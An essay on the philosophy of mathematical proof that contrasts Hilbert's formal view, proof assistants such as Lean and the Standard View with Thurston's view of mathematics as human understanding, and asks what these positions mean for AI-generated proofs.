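# Formal proof and mathematical understanding: two views of what mathematics is, and what they imply for AI-generated proofs

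## Formal proofs, informal proofs and the question between them

A mathematical proof is an argument that compels anyone who accepts its assumptions and follows its steps to accept its conclusion. Since the early twentieth century, the word has had two meanings. For logicians, a proof is a list of symbolic formulas that obeys fixed rules, with every step spelled out so exactly that a machine can check it. For most working mathematicians, it is an argument in ordinary language that convinces trained readers and, at its best, shows them why the result holds.

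For decades the difference between formal and informal proofs mattered mainly to philosophers and a small community of programmers. It matters more now that AI systems produce both kinds, including proofs of famous conjectures. Whether any work remains after such a proof depends on what one thinks mathematics is for, and mathematicians disagree about that.

### A formal proof in full

The definition of proof that logicians use goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to end all doubt about the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, proposed to turn every mathematical statement into a formula and to take certain formulas as axioms. A proof is then an array of steps, each using the rule that logicians call *modus ponens*, which allows one to write down T from a formula S and the formula "S implies T". Each formula that a step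 starts from must be an axiom, come from an axiom by substitution, or be the result of an earlier step. A formula is provable if it is an axiom or the last formula of a proof.

A small example shows what this requires. Let p be any statement, and consider the claim "p implies p", which nobody doubts. The proof below uses two axiom schemes from modern textbooks, a shorter list than Hilbert's own. A scheme is a pattern in which any formulas can replace A, B and C. The arrow means "implies".

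- Scheme A1: A → (B → A)
- Scheme A2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

In the Open Logic Project's *Examples of Derivações*, part of a free logic textbook, the derivation takes five lines:

| Line | Formula | Why one may write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ((p → p) → p) | A1, with p for A and (p → p) for B |
| 2 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | A2, with p for A, (p → p) for B and p for C |
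| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | modus ponens from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | A1, with p for both A and B |
| 5 | p → p | modus ponens from lines 4 and 3 |

A person would say: "Suppose p is true; then p is true."

That sentence relies on assuming something for the sake of argument and later dropping the assumption, which the little system does not allow. The five lines prove the same formula without doing this, and finding them takes some ingenuity. The formula p → p fits neither scheme, so the last step has to be modus ponens. Using p → (p → p) for that step would require first proving p, which could be false. The Open Logic Project therefore uses scheme A2, which ends in A → C, and puts p for both A and C. The two formulas still needed, p → (B → p) and p → B, both fit scheme A1 if B is p → p.

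Checking the result takes no ingenuity. One compares each line with the two patterns, or with the lines above it, without needing to know what p means. Kurt Gödel, the logician who had shown the limits of Hilbert's plan in 1931, made this point in a 1933 lecture quoted by Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) in *Thinking Machines*. He said the rules refer only to the outward structure of formulas, so they could be applied by someone who knew nothing about mathematics, "or by a ...".

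### The proofs that journals print

Almost nobody publishes proofs like this one. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Stepan Nesterov (2026) says he knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article that kept strictly to Hilbert's system. Journals print informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary language and notation that leave out many steps trained readers can fill in. Dierk Schleicher (2024) defines a proof in practical terms as "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader."

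An informal proof can be careful, and Asperti and colleagues mention "prose proofs" as a name that doesn't suggest otherwise. Formal and informal proofs differ in how each step is judged. A formal system lists every permitted move in advance, whereas the reader of an informal proof has to understand each step in order to accept it, and may ask for more explanation. In *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2020), Jeremy Avigad describes a reader who asks how the author defines a term or why a claim follows, and the answer leads to further questions. If the proof is correct and its author capable, the questions end at terms and inferences that everyone in the field already shares. Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the main defenders of the formal standard.

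Journals print proofs in prose partly because formal proofs are long. In *Formal Proof*, a 2008 survey for mathematicians, Thomas Hales recalls that Bourbaki, a group of mostly French authors, laid out a formal foundation for mathematics but called writing mathematics out in it "absolutely unrealizable". By one calculation, the full definition of the number 1 in their system takes more than four trillion symbols. Bourbaki never meant anyone to use the system this way, and systems built for use are far more compact. Even so, the formal version of a proof is normally longer than the prose version. Specialists call the ratio of formal length to prose length the de Bruijn factor, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who noticed that it varies little from one proof to the next.

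Long lists of tiny steps are also hard for a human referee to check reliably. Avigad calculates that if a reader has a one percent chance of misjudging any given step, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake is about 37 percent, and through four hundred steps it is below 2 percent. Proving a straightforward result in number theory from the axioms of set theory can take thousands of steps.

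A reader may also want a proof to explain why the theorem is true. The five lines above establish that p implies p, but hardly anyone would learn from them *why* it does, whereas the prose sentence makes the reason clear at once. From a prose proof of a real theorem, an expert learns which idea the argument depends on and which parts are routine, and may be able to use that idea elsewhere.

### How a computer checks a proof

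Computers made the length of formal proofs less of an obstacle. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs step by step, first appeared around 1970. Lean is the one most used for AI-generated mathematics today.

The user first writes the necessary definitions and the theorem in the proof assistant's language, which resembles a programming language, and then supplies a proof. The user gives short commands, such as to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and the assistant expands them into elementary steps. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks each step against the permitted rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Lean stores a proof as one large expression instead of a list of lines, but its kernel checks the proof on the same principle. Its proof of "p implies p" can be as short as `fun h => h`, a function that takes a proof of p and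 returns it, which is fairly close to how a person would explain it.

The kernel is kept small because the reliability of the checking depends on it. Hales uses an older assistant, HOL Light, to show how little one has to trust. It has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, and its design allows theorems to be created only through these and new definitions. The rest of the software may contain mistakes, and so may the work of the person or program that wrote the proof, but a sound kernel will reject every invalid proof, however many a language model produces.

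Starting from the axioms each time would be impractical, so users of a proof assistant share a library. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, contains definitions and theorems that volunteers have written and Lean has checked. Anyone proving something new can cite them, as an author cites a textbook. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, considers such libraries a better measure of progress than the big theorems people formalize with them, because a recent result becomes accessible only when the library contains the mathematics it depends on, from arithmetic up to graduate courses. A library also allows repairs that paper does not, because when someone weakens an assumption in an old theorem, the assistant can show at once which later results break and which now hold more generally.

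Formalization means turning an informal statement or proof into a formal one. In the traditional procedure, as Hales describes it, a person first rewrites the printed proof at much greater length, making every assumption explicit and treating every case. If the original shows that a network can lie flat without crossings by drawing it, the rewritten version must replace the drawing with an argument. Someone then writes the script for the computer. People must still decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and Avigad notes that this needs a careful audit when the statement builds on complicated definitions.

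When an AI system does the translation, it is called autoformalization. A case from early 2026 shows how far it had come. In 2016 the mathematician Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement packs equal spheres most densely in eight dimensions. In 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began a project to formalize the proof in Lean, and a growing team wrote a detailed plan, called a blueprint, and much of the code. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts how Math Inc., a company that had contributed to the project earlier, went quiet and then finished the formal proof with its AI agent, Gauss. The agent then formalized the corresponding theorem in twenty-four dimensions without further help from the team.

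The team had mixed feelings. Avigad calls the finished formalization "on its own, … close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had wanted to understand her proof better and to build a library that others could use. AI-generated proofs, however, tend to be wordy and written only for the task at hand. The company has since agreed to help improve the code.

### Two views and two questions

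Whether this reaction makes sense depends on which of two views of mathematics one holds. On the formal view, mathematics is a body of formally stated claims to be settled, and a proof succeeds when it is, or could be turned into, a formal proof. On the understanding view, the aim of mathematics is understanding, so some correct results and proofs are worth more than others.

The two views mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The formal view is chiefly about what makes an argument a proof, and the understanding view about which statements are worth proving and which proofs are worth having. Someone can be strict about what counts as a proof and still think most provable statements aren't worth proving.

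Avigad defends what philosophers call the Standard View, in which the correctness of an informal proof depends on the existence of a formal one. In the same article, he argues that anyone who adopts this standard must also give a better account of mathematical understanding, because people could not judge long proofs reliably without that understanding. His verdict on the sphere-packing code is consistent with this position, since he can accept that the code meets his standard of correctness and still ask what it is good for.

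Hilbert is a more surprising example. In the same lecture where he defines proof as the manipulation of signs, he defends his own 1896 theorem on the ground that it replaced long and unclear arguments by others. He believed that only his proof uncovered "the inner reason" for the result. He also prized existence proofs (which show that something exists without constructing it) for their brevity and economy of thought. These judgments rank correct proofs by what they reveal, and they do not follow from the definition of a formal proof.

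The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson disagree with Avigad about what a proof is, but much less about what makes a proof valuable. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. They accept that good informal proofs can generally be formalized. In their view, this is because logicians designed formal systems to fit the reasoning mathematicians already used, so the fact that a proof can be formalized cannot explain why its reasoning is good. They conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics, and add in a note that many advocates of the Standard View can and will agree.

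Hardly anyone, then, defends the extreme claim that every statement equally deserves a proof. Once the small system above has p → p, scheme A1 and modus ponens yield q → (p → p) for any statement q, then r → (q → (p → p)), and so on forever. All of these theorems have flawless formal proofs, but no journal would publish them. The claim is useful mainly as a limiting case. In a 1999 thought experiment that Weatherall and Wolfson retell, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. The oracle would complete mathematics if settling statements were all that mattered, but Rav thought it would ruin the subject, because people invent their concepts and methods while they search for proofs.

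The two questions are not entirely separate. A formal proof that a machine has found and checked, but that no person has followed, is plainly a proof by Hilbert's definition. It is arguably not yet one by Schleicher's practical definition, which requires a proof to convince an educated reader. When people wrote nearly all proofs, such cases were rare enough that mathematicians could leave the disagreement to philosophers.

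It stopped being rare in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to offer proofs of decades-old conjectures every week, and on September 8 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians now have to decide what to do with such proofs. Avigad (2026) had already remarked in August, in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, that the technology was turning his colleagues everywhere into philosophers.

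## The case for mathematics as a formal system

In August 1900, Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris that every mathematical question can be answered. Much of the formal view grew out of this conviction. If a finite chain of logical steps can settle any question, it makes sense to ask exactly what counts as a step. Hilbert defined a formal proof about 25 years later.

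### Hilbert's programme

In his published lecture *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) said that a question could be settled by either an answer or a proof that no solution is possible. Mathematicians had settled the ancient problem of squaring the circle in the second way. He named questions that nobody then knew how to approach, such as whether infinitely many primes have the form 2ⁿ + 1, and said that a finite number of "purely logical processes" must decide them. He admitted that every mathematician shared this belief but nobody had proved it. His slogan was that mathematics has no *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know".

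In the same lecture he argued that the effort to be rigorous forces people to find simpler methods, so rigor does not make mathematics harder to follow. His main example was the calculus of variations, the study of how to find the curve or surface that minimizes some quantity. Karl Weierstrass had made the subject more rigorous, which let mathematicians drop long calculations that the older, looser methods had needed.

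In the 1920s Hilbert turned his conviction into a research programme. Set theory had by then produced contradictions, and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had rejected some common ways of reasoning about infinite collections. Hilbert wanted to keep those ways of reasoning and prove them safe. He planned to write all of mathematics in one formal system, then show that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since a formal proof is a finite arrangement of signs, the second step would require only elementary reasoning about finite arrangements, which even Brouwer would accept. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) quotes Hilbert on mathematics: "To found it I do not need God, as does Kronecker". Leopold Kronecker, an earlier critic of infinite methods, had supposedly said that God made the integers and people made the rest.

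Hilbert also hoped that the system would be complete, meaning that it would prove or refute every statement in its language. He and his student Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether a formula follows from the rules of logic. In 1930 he ended a speech in his home town of Königsberg with the words "We must know, We shall know", as the historian Jeremy Gray recounts.

### One library for all important mathematics

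Hilbert never expected anyone to write out ordinary mathematics in his system, but six decades later computers had made it conceivable. *The QED Manifesto* (1994), by an anonymous group of researchers, proposed a single computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge, with a machine-checked proof for every entry. About thirty researchers discussed the idea at a workshop, and virtually all of them thought it worth pursuing, according to the report by Argonne National Laboratory.

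The QED group gave nine reasons for building the library. Perhaps the foremost, it said, was that the library would be a cultural monument to human thought, comparable to the pyramids. Most of the others were practical. Mathematics had grown too large for anyone to know even its most important results. Few people, if any, would ever understand the whole proof of the four color theorem (four colors are enough for any map) or the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over thousands of journal pages. With the library, a mathematician could build on such theorems "without the need for minute comprehension of the details". The group counted this as a benefit, though someone who thinks mathematics is for understanding may see it as a loss.

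To build the library, formalizers would also have to state what the group called "mathlore", facts so basic to a field that nobody teaches them or writes them down. They would tend to generalize definitions to save work, which would reveal where different fields use the same technique.

The whole library was to rest on a "root logic" that takes only a few pages to describe, so that many people could write their own checkers for it and compare results. The group wrote that it would not matter for soundness whether humans, "dumb programs" or "smart programs" had supplied the proofs. Mathematicians now treat AI-generated formal proofs this way. The group had little interest in machines that discover mathematics, and thought that people who could have been building the library had been drawn to AI instead.

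The project soon faded. Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, looked back at it in 2007 and found that mathematicians weren't regularly using any such system. He blamed the small number of people working on formalization and the lack of a killer application. Months of hard work gave a formalizer files that looked like computer code and proved a theorem everyone already believed. Mathlib has since come closest to the plan, and AI provers have arguably given formalization its killer application, because they produce more proofs than people have time to referee.

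### What the Standard View claims

A library of this kind can hold ordinary mathematics only if ordinary proofs have formal counterparts. According to the Standard View, they do, and having one is what makes a proof correct. *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, by Burgess and De Toffoli, gives a common wording of this view, in which an argument is a rigorous proof exactly when someone could "in principle" turn it into a formal one. Defenders of the view disagree about what "in principle" means.

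In 1986, the American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane described published proofs as sketches detailed enough for a routine translation into formal proofs. Bourbaki had earlier called this translation an exercise of patience. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, the philosopher Yacin Hamami (2019) takes "routine" literally, to mean that an algorithm could do the translation. He divides it into three stages, which connect four levels of detail. One step from the usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction illustrates the stages. The proof starts from the assumption that a² = 2b² for whole numbers a and b. It follows that a² is even, and therefore that a is even.

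1. At the level of the printed page, the text says "a² is even, so a is even", perhaps without a reason.
2. At the next level, every step is one that a trained reader accepts at a glance. This reader has met the lemma that n is even whenever n² is, and uses it as a ready-made rule.
3. One level down, the lemma's own proof replaces the rule. If n were odd, it would equal 2k + 1 for some k, and n² would equal 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. Any results used in that proof get the same treatment, until only the axioms and basic logic that students start with remain.
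4. At the formal level, the definitions of "even" and "number" replace the words, and each basic inference becomes a series of moves that the formal system permits.

According to Hamami, mathematicians in practice judge a proof by breaking its steps into smaller ones until each matches a rule from their training. He also holds that a proof ought to be translatable into a formal proof. The Standard View, as he reconstructs it, claims that any proof that passes the mathematicians' test also meets this second condition. His reason is that students build these rules out of simpler ones, so it must be possible to take the rules apart again.

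Jody Azzouni, another philosopher, denies that informal proofs are abbreviated formal ones. In his "derivation-indicator" view, an informal proof convinces other mathematicians that a formal derivation exists, even if it lacks the information needed to write that derivation down. Avigad's claim is weaker than Hamami's in another respect. He holds that people can turn a correct proof into a formal derivation with enough work, and Weatherall and Wolfson report that he would like a weaker word for this than "translated". The work may include filling gaps and correcting mistakes, which goes beyond translating.

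Formalizers' accounts of their work fit Avigad's version better than Hamami's. They usually find that they cannot just follow the printed text and must first rethink the definitions and reorganize the argument. Hamami could reply that an algorithm may exist even if nobody knows how to write it. This makes his version hard to refute, but it also means we can infer little from it about how much skill formalizing takes.

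### Why mathematicians agree

Mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. This is unusual among scholars, and the Standard View offers an explanation. On Azzouni's account, mathematicians agree because they are all tracking whether a derivation exists. This fits Mac Lane's and Bourbaki's observation that people repair a doubtful proof by moving it closer to a formal text, and stop when nobody sees any point in going further.

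A simpler explanation is that mathematicians agree because they have had the same training. Hamami's description of how they judge proofs doesn't use formal proof, and he points out that one can accept this description and still reject the Standard View. But people with the same training can also share a mistake. On the Standard View, a proof that a whole field has accepted is still mistaken if no derivation matches it. Defenders of the view can also predict that people who try to formalize an accepted proof will nearly always succeed after some repairs. The formal libraries, which now cover most of an undergraduate degree and a good deal beyond it, support this prediction. Critics doubt that a proof is convincing because a derivation exists, but few of them dispute that formalization has succeeded.

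### Errors, length and reputation

The practical case for formal proof starts from the fact that referees miss errors, and it does not depend on this philosophy. The QED group cited estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 new mathematical papers a year and noted that nobody knew how many contained errors. Some errors last a long time. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, had published with Mikhail Kapranov. Voevodsky later said that he had believed the theorem until 2013, by which time he was one of the best-known advocates of computer-checked proof.

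Other proofs are too long for referees to check completely. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After several years, a panel of referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not fully certify it. Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014.

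Formal checking also makes the author's name irrelevant. The QED group hoped that "Has it been checked by the QED system?" would become the standard way to ask whether someone had proved a theorem, because the answer would be "immune to pressures of emotion, fashion, and politics". This would help unknown authors, whose long proofs may never find a reader, and protect the field from errors in famous authors' proofs, which people tend to believe without checking. Johan Commelin, a mathematician and Lean user, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that when he considered formalizing a theorem by Peter Scholze, he worried others would say "we already knew this, Peter proved it", although Scholze himself was not so sure that his proof was correct.

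### What Scholze learned from a proof assistant

Scholze, who works in Bonn and won the Fields Medal in 2018, had been developing a new foundation for the study of continuity with Dustin Clausen. They want to replace topological spaces, the standard notion of a space, with what they call condensed sets. Decimal expansions illustrate the idea. Every number between 0 and 1 can be written as an endless string of digits. These strings form a kind of dust, with no continuous stretches. Gluing together the strings that name the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns the dust into a continuous line. Condensed sets describe every space by how such dust maps into it.

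One theorem determined whether this works for the real numbers, and so for a large part of analysis. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze (2020) challenged users of proof assistants to formalize its proof. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the argument. As far as he knew, nobody else had dared to look at the details, and the study groups working through his lecture notes had all stopped before reaching it. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake could stay hidden, and being "99.9% sure" was not enough for something so basic. He also worried that he could persuade people of a wrong proof. He had twice received full marks for wrong solutions when trying out for the mathematical olympiad, and top mathematicians had once approved his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal error turned up.

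Commelin led the project, with Scholze available to answer questions. The team had checked the hardest part by June 2021 and finished on 14 July 2022. In a discussion of the announcement, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2022), Commelin and his colleagues counted about 91,000 lines of Lean, including about 3,400 lemmas.

In a second post, in June 2021, Scholze reported that the proof was right apart from small imprecisions, one of which had made him nervous for a day. Commelin had discovered that a simple, explicit construction could replace a complicated one the original proof had borrowed from older work. Scholze also said that he now understood why his argument worked. The team had needed to formalize a fair amount of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. This made him see for the first time that the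 proof turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the integers.

The experiment is the best evidence that formalizing can produce understanding, and it agrees with what Hilbert said about rigor in 1900. But the understanding came from people deciding how to state each lemma, asking Scholze what he had meant, and looking for ways to avoid the parts that were painful to write. The final check in Lean gave him only certainty. If an AI agent had written the same 91,000 lines overnight, he would have had that certainty, but perhaps not the insight about convexity.

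Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the project and now helps maintain Mathlib, has generalized this argument. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, Nuccio (2026) is impatient with colleagues who respond to AI by declaring that mathematics is really about understanding. He writes that the word is vague, and that the profession has for years rewarded papers in leading journals much more than time spent trying to understand something. He asks whether there could be a certificate of understanding that others can inspect and reproduce, and answers that formalizing by hand is one way to produce it. Before writing any code, the formalizer has to ask whether a definition has the right generality, whether a long computation hides a simple idea, and whether several similar arguments follow a common pattern. The finished files record the answers. Nuccio would like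 mathematicians to treat this kind of formalization as a full branch of their subject, and he thinks it has very little to do with AI.

He is more persuasive about the work of formalization than about the certificate it produces. Lean accepts a correct but clumsy file as readily as an elegant one, and the AI-written code for the sphere-packing theorem passed the same test as code that people had thought about for months. A reader who knows the subject can often tell the two apart by looking at the definitions and structure, but then the evidence of understanding comes from the reader's judgment, since the proof assistant certifies only the theorem.

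### Whether a machine could prove everything

In its most ambitious form, the formal view aims to settle every mathematical question, and a simple method seems to do this. A computer writes out every possible string of symbols in order of length. It checks whether each string is a valid proof and, if so, prints the last line. Every theorem of the system will eventually be printed. If the system is also complete, as Hilbert hoped, the computer can answer any question, because either the statement or its negation will appear.

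Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is free of contradictions, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a machine can recognize, then some sentence in its language has neither a proof nor a disproof in the system. Someone waiting for either may therefore wait forever. Gödel announced his result in Königsberg the day before Hilbert gave his speech there.

Gödel did this by giving every formula and every list of formulas a code number. "This list is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which can be checked by calculation within the system. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If the system proved G, some number would be the code of that proof, and a calculation within the system would confirm this, proving that G is false. A system without contradictions cannot prove both G and its negation, so G has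 no proof and is therefore true. To show that G has no disproof either, Gödel needed a stronger assumption than freedom from contradiction, but J. Barkley Rosser later adjusted the sentence so that freedom from contradiction is enough.

A second theorem in the same paper did more damage to Hilbert's programme. It showed that a system of this kind cannot prove itself free of contradictions, and the elementary reasoning Hilbert wanted to use for such a proof seems to fit inside these systems. Gödel wrote that he had not refuted Hilbert's viewpoint, since there might be elementary arguments that no single system captures. Gray notes that such proofs have been elusive.

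Gödel's theorems do not change what a formal proof is or whether it can be checked, so they do not weaken the Standard View, which concerns the proofs people have. But they end the hope for one system that answers every question. Adding G as a new axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has an undecided sentence of its own. Not all such sentences are artificial. The continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list, is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. This arguably settles the problem by the standard of Hilbert's 1900 lecture, in which he accepted proofs that a problem has no solution "under the given hypotheses".

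In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide which formulas are provable. Their result also rules out the hope that every question is provable, refutable or demonstrably out of reach. To prove it, they first needed an exact definition of a procedure. In Turing's version, which Nesterov sets out, a function is computable if a Turing machine, a very simple idealized computer, can start from any number and halt with the function's value for that number on its tape. Logicians generally accept that this definition covers everything we would call an algorithm, and Nesterov knows of no serious counterexample.

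Turing showed that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A formula can express that a given program halts, so a procedure for deciding whether any formula is provable would also predict halting, and therefore cannot exist.

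A provable statement will eventually appear on the printout of theorems, but if a statement has not appeared after a thousand years, there is in general no way to know whether it ever will. For the same reason, no trustworthy system can prove, of every undecidable statement, that it is undecidable. If one could, a computer could print its theorems alongside those of the original system and eventually find a proof, a disproof or a proof of undecidability for any statement. This would be a decision procedure, which cannot exist. Some short theorems also have only extremely long proofs, and no formula can predict the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. If there were such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every string up to the predicted length.

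The ambition can still be achieved in some narrower areas of mathematics. Alfred Tarski, for instance, found a procedure that decides every statement of elementary geometry. These results also don't prevent people or machines from finding proofs of hard theorems, since a search can succeed even when success isn't guaranteed. The QED group knew that mechanical theorem proving was full of "unsolvable problems", and designed its library to check proofs that someone else would find.

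Blind search fails much earlier because there are too many strings to try. The five-line proof of "p implies p" takes 71 symbols from an alphabet of five, counting a mark between lines. A computer that tried strings in order of length would test more than 10⁴⁹ shorter ones first. At a billion billion strings per second, this would take over 10²³ years, trillions of times the age of the universe. A program that wrote down only valid steps would find this proof quickly, but the number of valid steps also multiplies with every line, and real theorems need thousands of lines.

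Anyone who wants to prove real theorems has to choose which statements to attempt and judge which steps look promising, and the rules of a formal system don't help with either. Even the Equational Theories Project, which set out in 2024 to settle some 22 million possible implications between simple algebraic laws, began with people deciding that those laws were worth studying. The QED group made the same kind of choice when it proposed starting with named theorems, which universities teach and mathematicians cite as important.

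## The case for mathematics as human understanding

People who hold the understanding view start from the choices that formal rules leave open. They think even a very long list of true statements would leave out most of what mathematicians want. The American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the view its best-known form. In a 2010 online post, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics exists only "in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". He had made the full argument in a 1994 essay. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget he was replying to critics of his own work.

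### A proposal to separate speculation from proof

In *Theoretical mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993) worried about the influence of physics on mathematics. String theorists, above all Edward Witten, were making striking mathematical claims without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to work in the same way. In physics, theorists propose ideas and experimenters test them. Jaffe and Quinn thought that proof plays the role of experiment in mathematics, since it makes claims reliable and often turns up something unexpected. They wanted to make speculative work respectable, provided that authors labelled it as speculative. Such papers would state conjectures instead of theorems, and whoever proved the conjectures would receive a major share of the credit.

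Jaffe and Quinn were mainly concerned about what happens when a famous mathematician claims a theorem but publishes only an outline. Others cannot safely build on the theorem, and nobody gains much by filling in the details, because mathematicians rarely give credit twice for the same result. Jaffe and Quinn called the outcome a "dead area". Jaffe had experienced something similar in 1973, when two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result in quantum field theory that he was trying to prove. Two years later they had still given no sign of a proof, so he and two colleagues went back to work and eventually found two proofs. The Russians later retracted their announcement.

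Jaffe and Quinn's article used Thurston's theorem about three-dimensional spaces as one of its cautionary examples. They called the theorem a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and wrote that it had become a roadblock for many researchers.

The journal printed replies from more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists. Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but feared that the proposal would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". Mac Lane, an early defender of the Standard View, thought the proposal gave speculation too much room. He wrote in the same collection that mathematicians reach results in very different ways, but that "it is not mathematics until it is finally proved."

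### Thurston's question

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) objected that Jaffe and Quinn had placed all mathematical work on one scale, from speculation to rigor. He thought that asking how mathematicians prove theorems already assumes that progress consists of theorems, so he preferred to ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics". He observed that people new to computers sometimes print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. He likewise attributed the controversy over the 1976 computer proof of the four color theorem to people's desire for a proof they could understand, since few doubted the theorem.

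Thurston also rejected the popular picture of mathematics, in which mathematicians start from axioms and look for chains of deductions that settle a stock of important questions. This picture does not explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn had added speculation as a source of questions, but in Thurston's view they still measured progress in theorems. He measured it by whether the work helps people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics.

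Thurston then had to explain how people understand mathematics, and he used the derivative as his example. The derivative of a function measures how fast the function is changing at a given point. He listed seven ways of thinking about the derivative, and the table applies each to the function x² at x = 3.

| Way of thinking | The derivative of x² at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | If x grows by an infinitely small h, x² grows by 6h + h². The ratio of the changes is 6 + h, which is infinitely close to 6. |
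| Symbolic | The rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹ turns x² into 2x, which equals 6. |
| Logical | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the ratio of the changes is within ε of 6 whenever x changes by less than δ, but not by zero. Here δ = ε works. |
| Geometric | The line that touches the curve at this point has slope 6. |
| Rate | An object that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t = 3. |
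| Approximation | Near 3, x² is close to 9 + 6(x − 3). For x = 3.01 this gives 9.06, and the exact value is 9.0601. |
| Microscopic | Under stronger and stronger magnification, the curve looks more and more like a straight line of slope 6. |

All seven give the answer 6. Thurston did not mean them as rival definitions, and he noted that the differences start to disappear when someone translates them into precise formal language. He remembered learning each one as something new and working hard to reconcile it with the others. The list could go on indefinitely. His entry 37 uses the vocabulary of advanced geometry to show that one person's clear mental image can intimidate someone else.

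If understanding varies this much from person to person, it may seem too vague to be the aim of a science. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. In Boston Review, the number theorist Michael Harris lists recent attempts to define it. One is that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. Another, close to Avigad's account, is that understanding means having the abilities that successful reasoning requires. Thurston admitted that he could only touch on the question lightly.

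Thurston's example of the derivative suggests that people can recognize particular pieces of understanding without a general definition. A teacher can check whether a student grasps the derivative as an approximation by asking for a quick estimate of 3.01², and can test the geometric idea by asking for a sketch. But this does not give people a single scale for ranking proofs, because a proof that helps a geometer may do little for an algebraist. Thurston saw the variety in how people understand mathematics as a reason to explain the same mathematics in several ways.

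He thought mathematicians did this badly on paper. Within a specialty, one expert can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper may run to 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask about the part they don't follow. The author of a paper translates ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate these back into ideas.

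### Can a community trust its own understanding?

Thurston's claim about reliability is the most disputable part of the essay. He held that mathematical knowledge is mainly in the minds of the people who work on a subject, and that written documents play a supporting role. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at noticing weak points in an argument. He cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Experts soon believed the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

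Thurston wanted mathematicians to keep their standards and make their proofs clearer and simpler, so that any weakness would be easy to find. He also considered computer formalization very worthwhile and expected it to enter everyday practice, although in 1994 he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant".

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), used the example of Wiles's proof against Thurston. The details of the proof were still inconclusive in December 1993, and they took this to show that written documents "really are primary". The proof did have a serious gap. The experts had been right about the main ideas, but they did not have a proof until Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap in 1994. Jaffe and Quinn added that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience, since most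 people cannot ask the leading experts and have to rely on what is in print.

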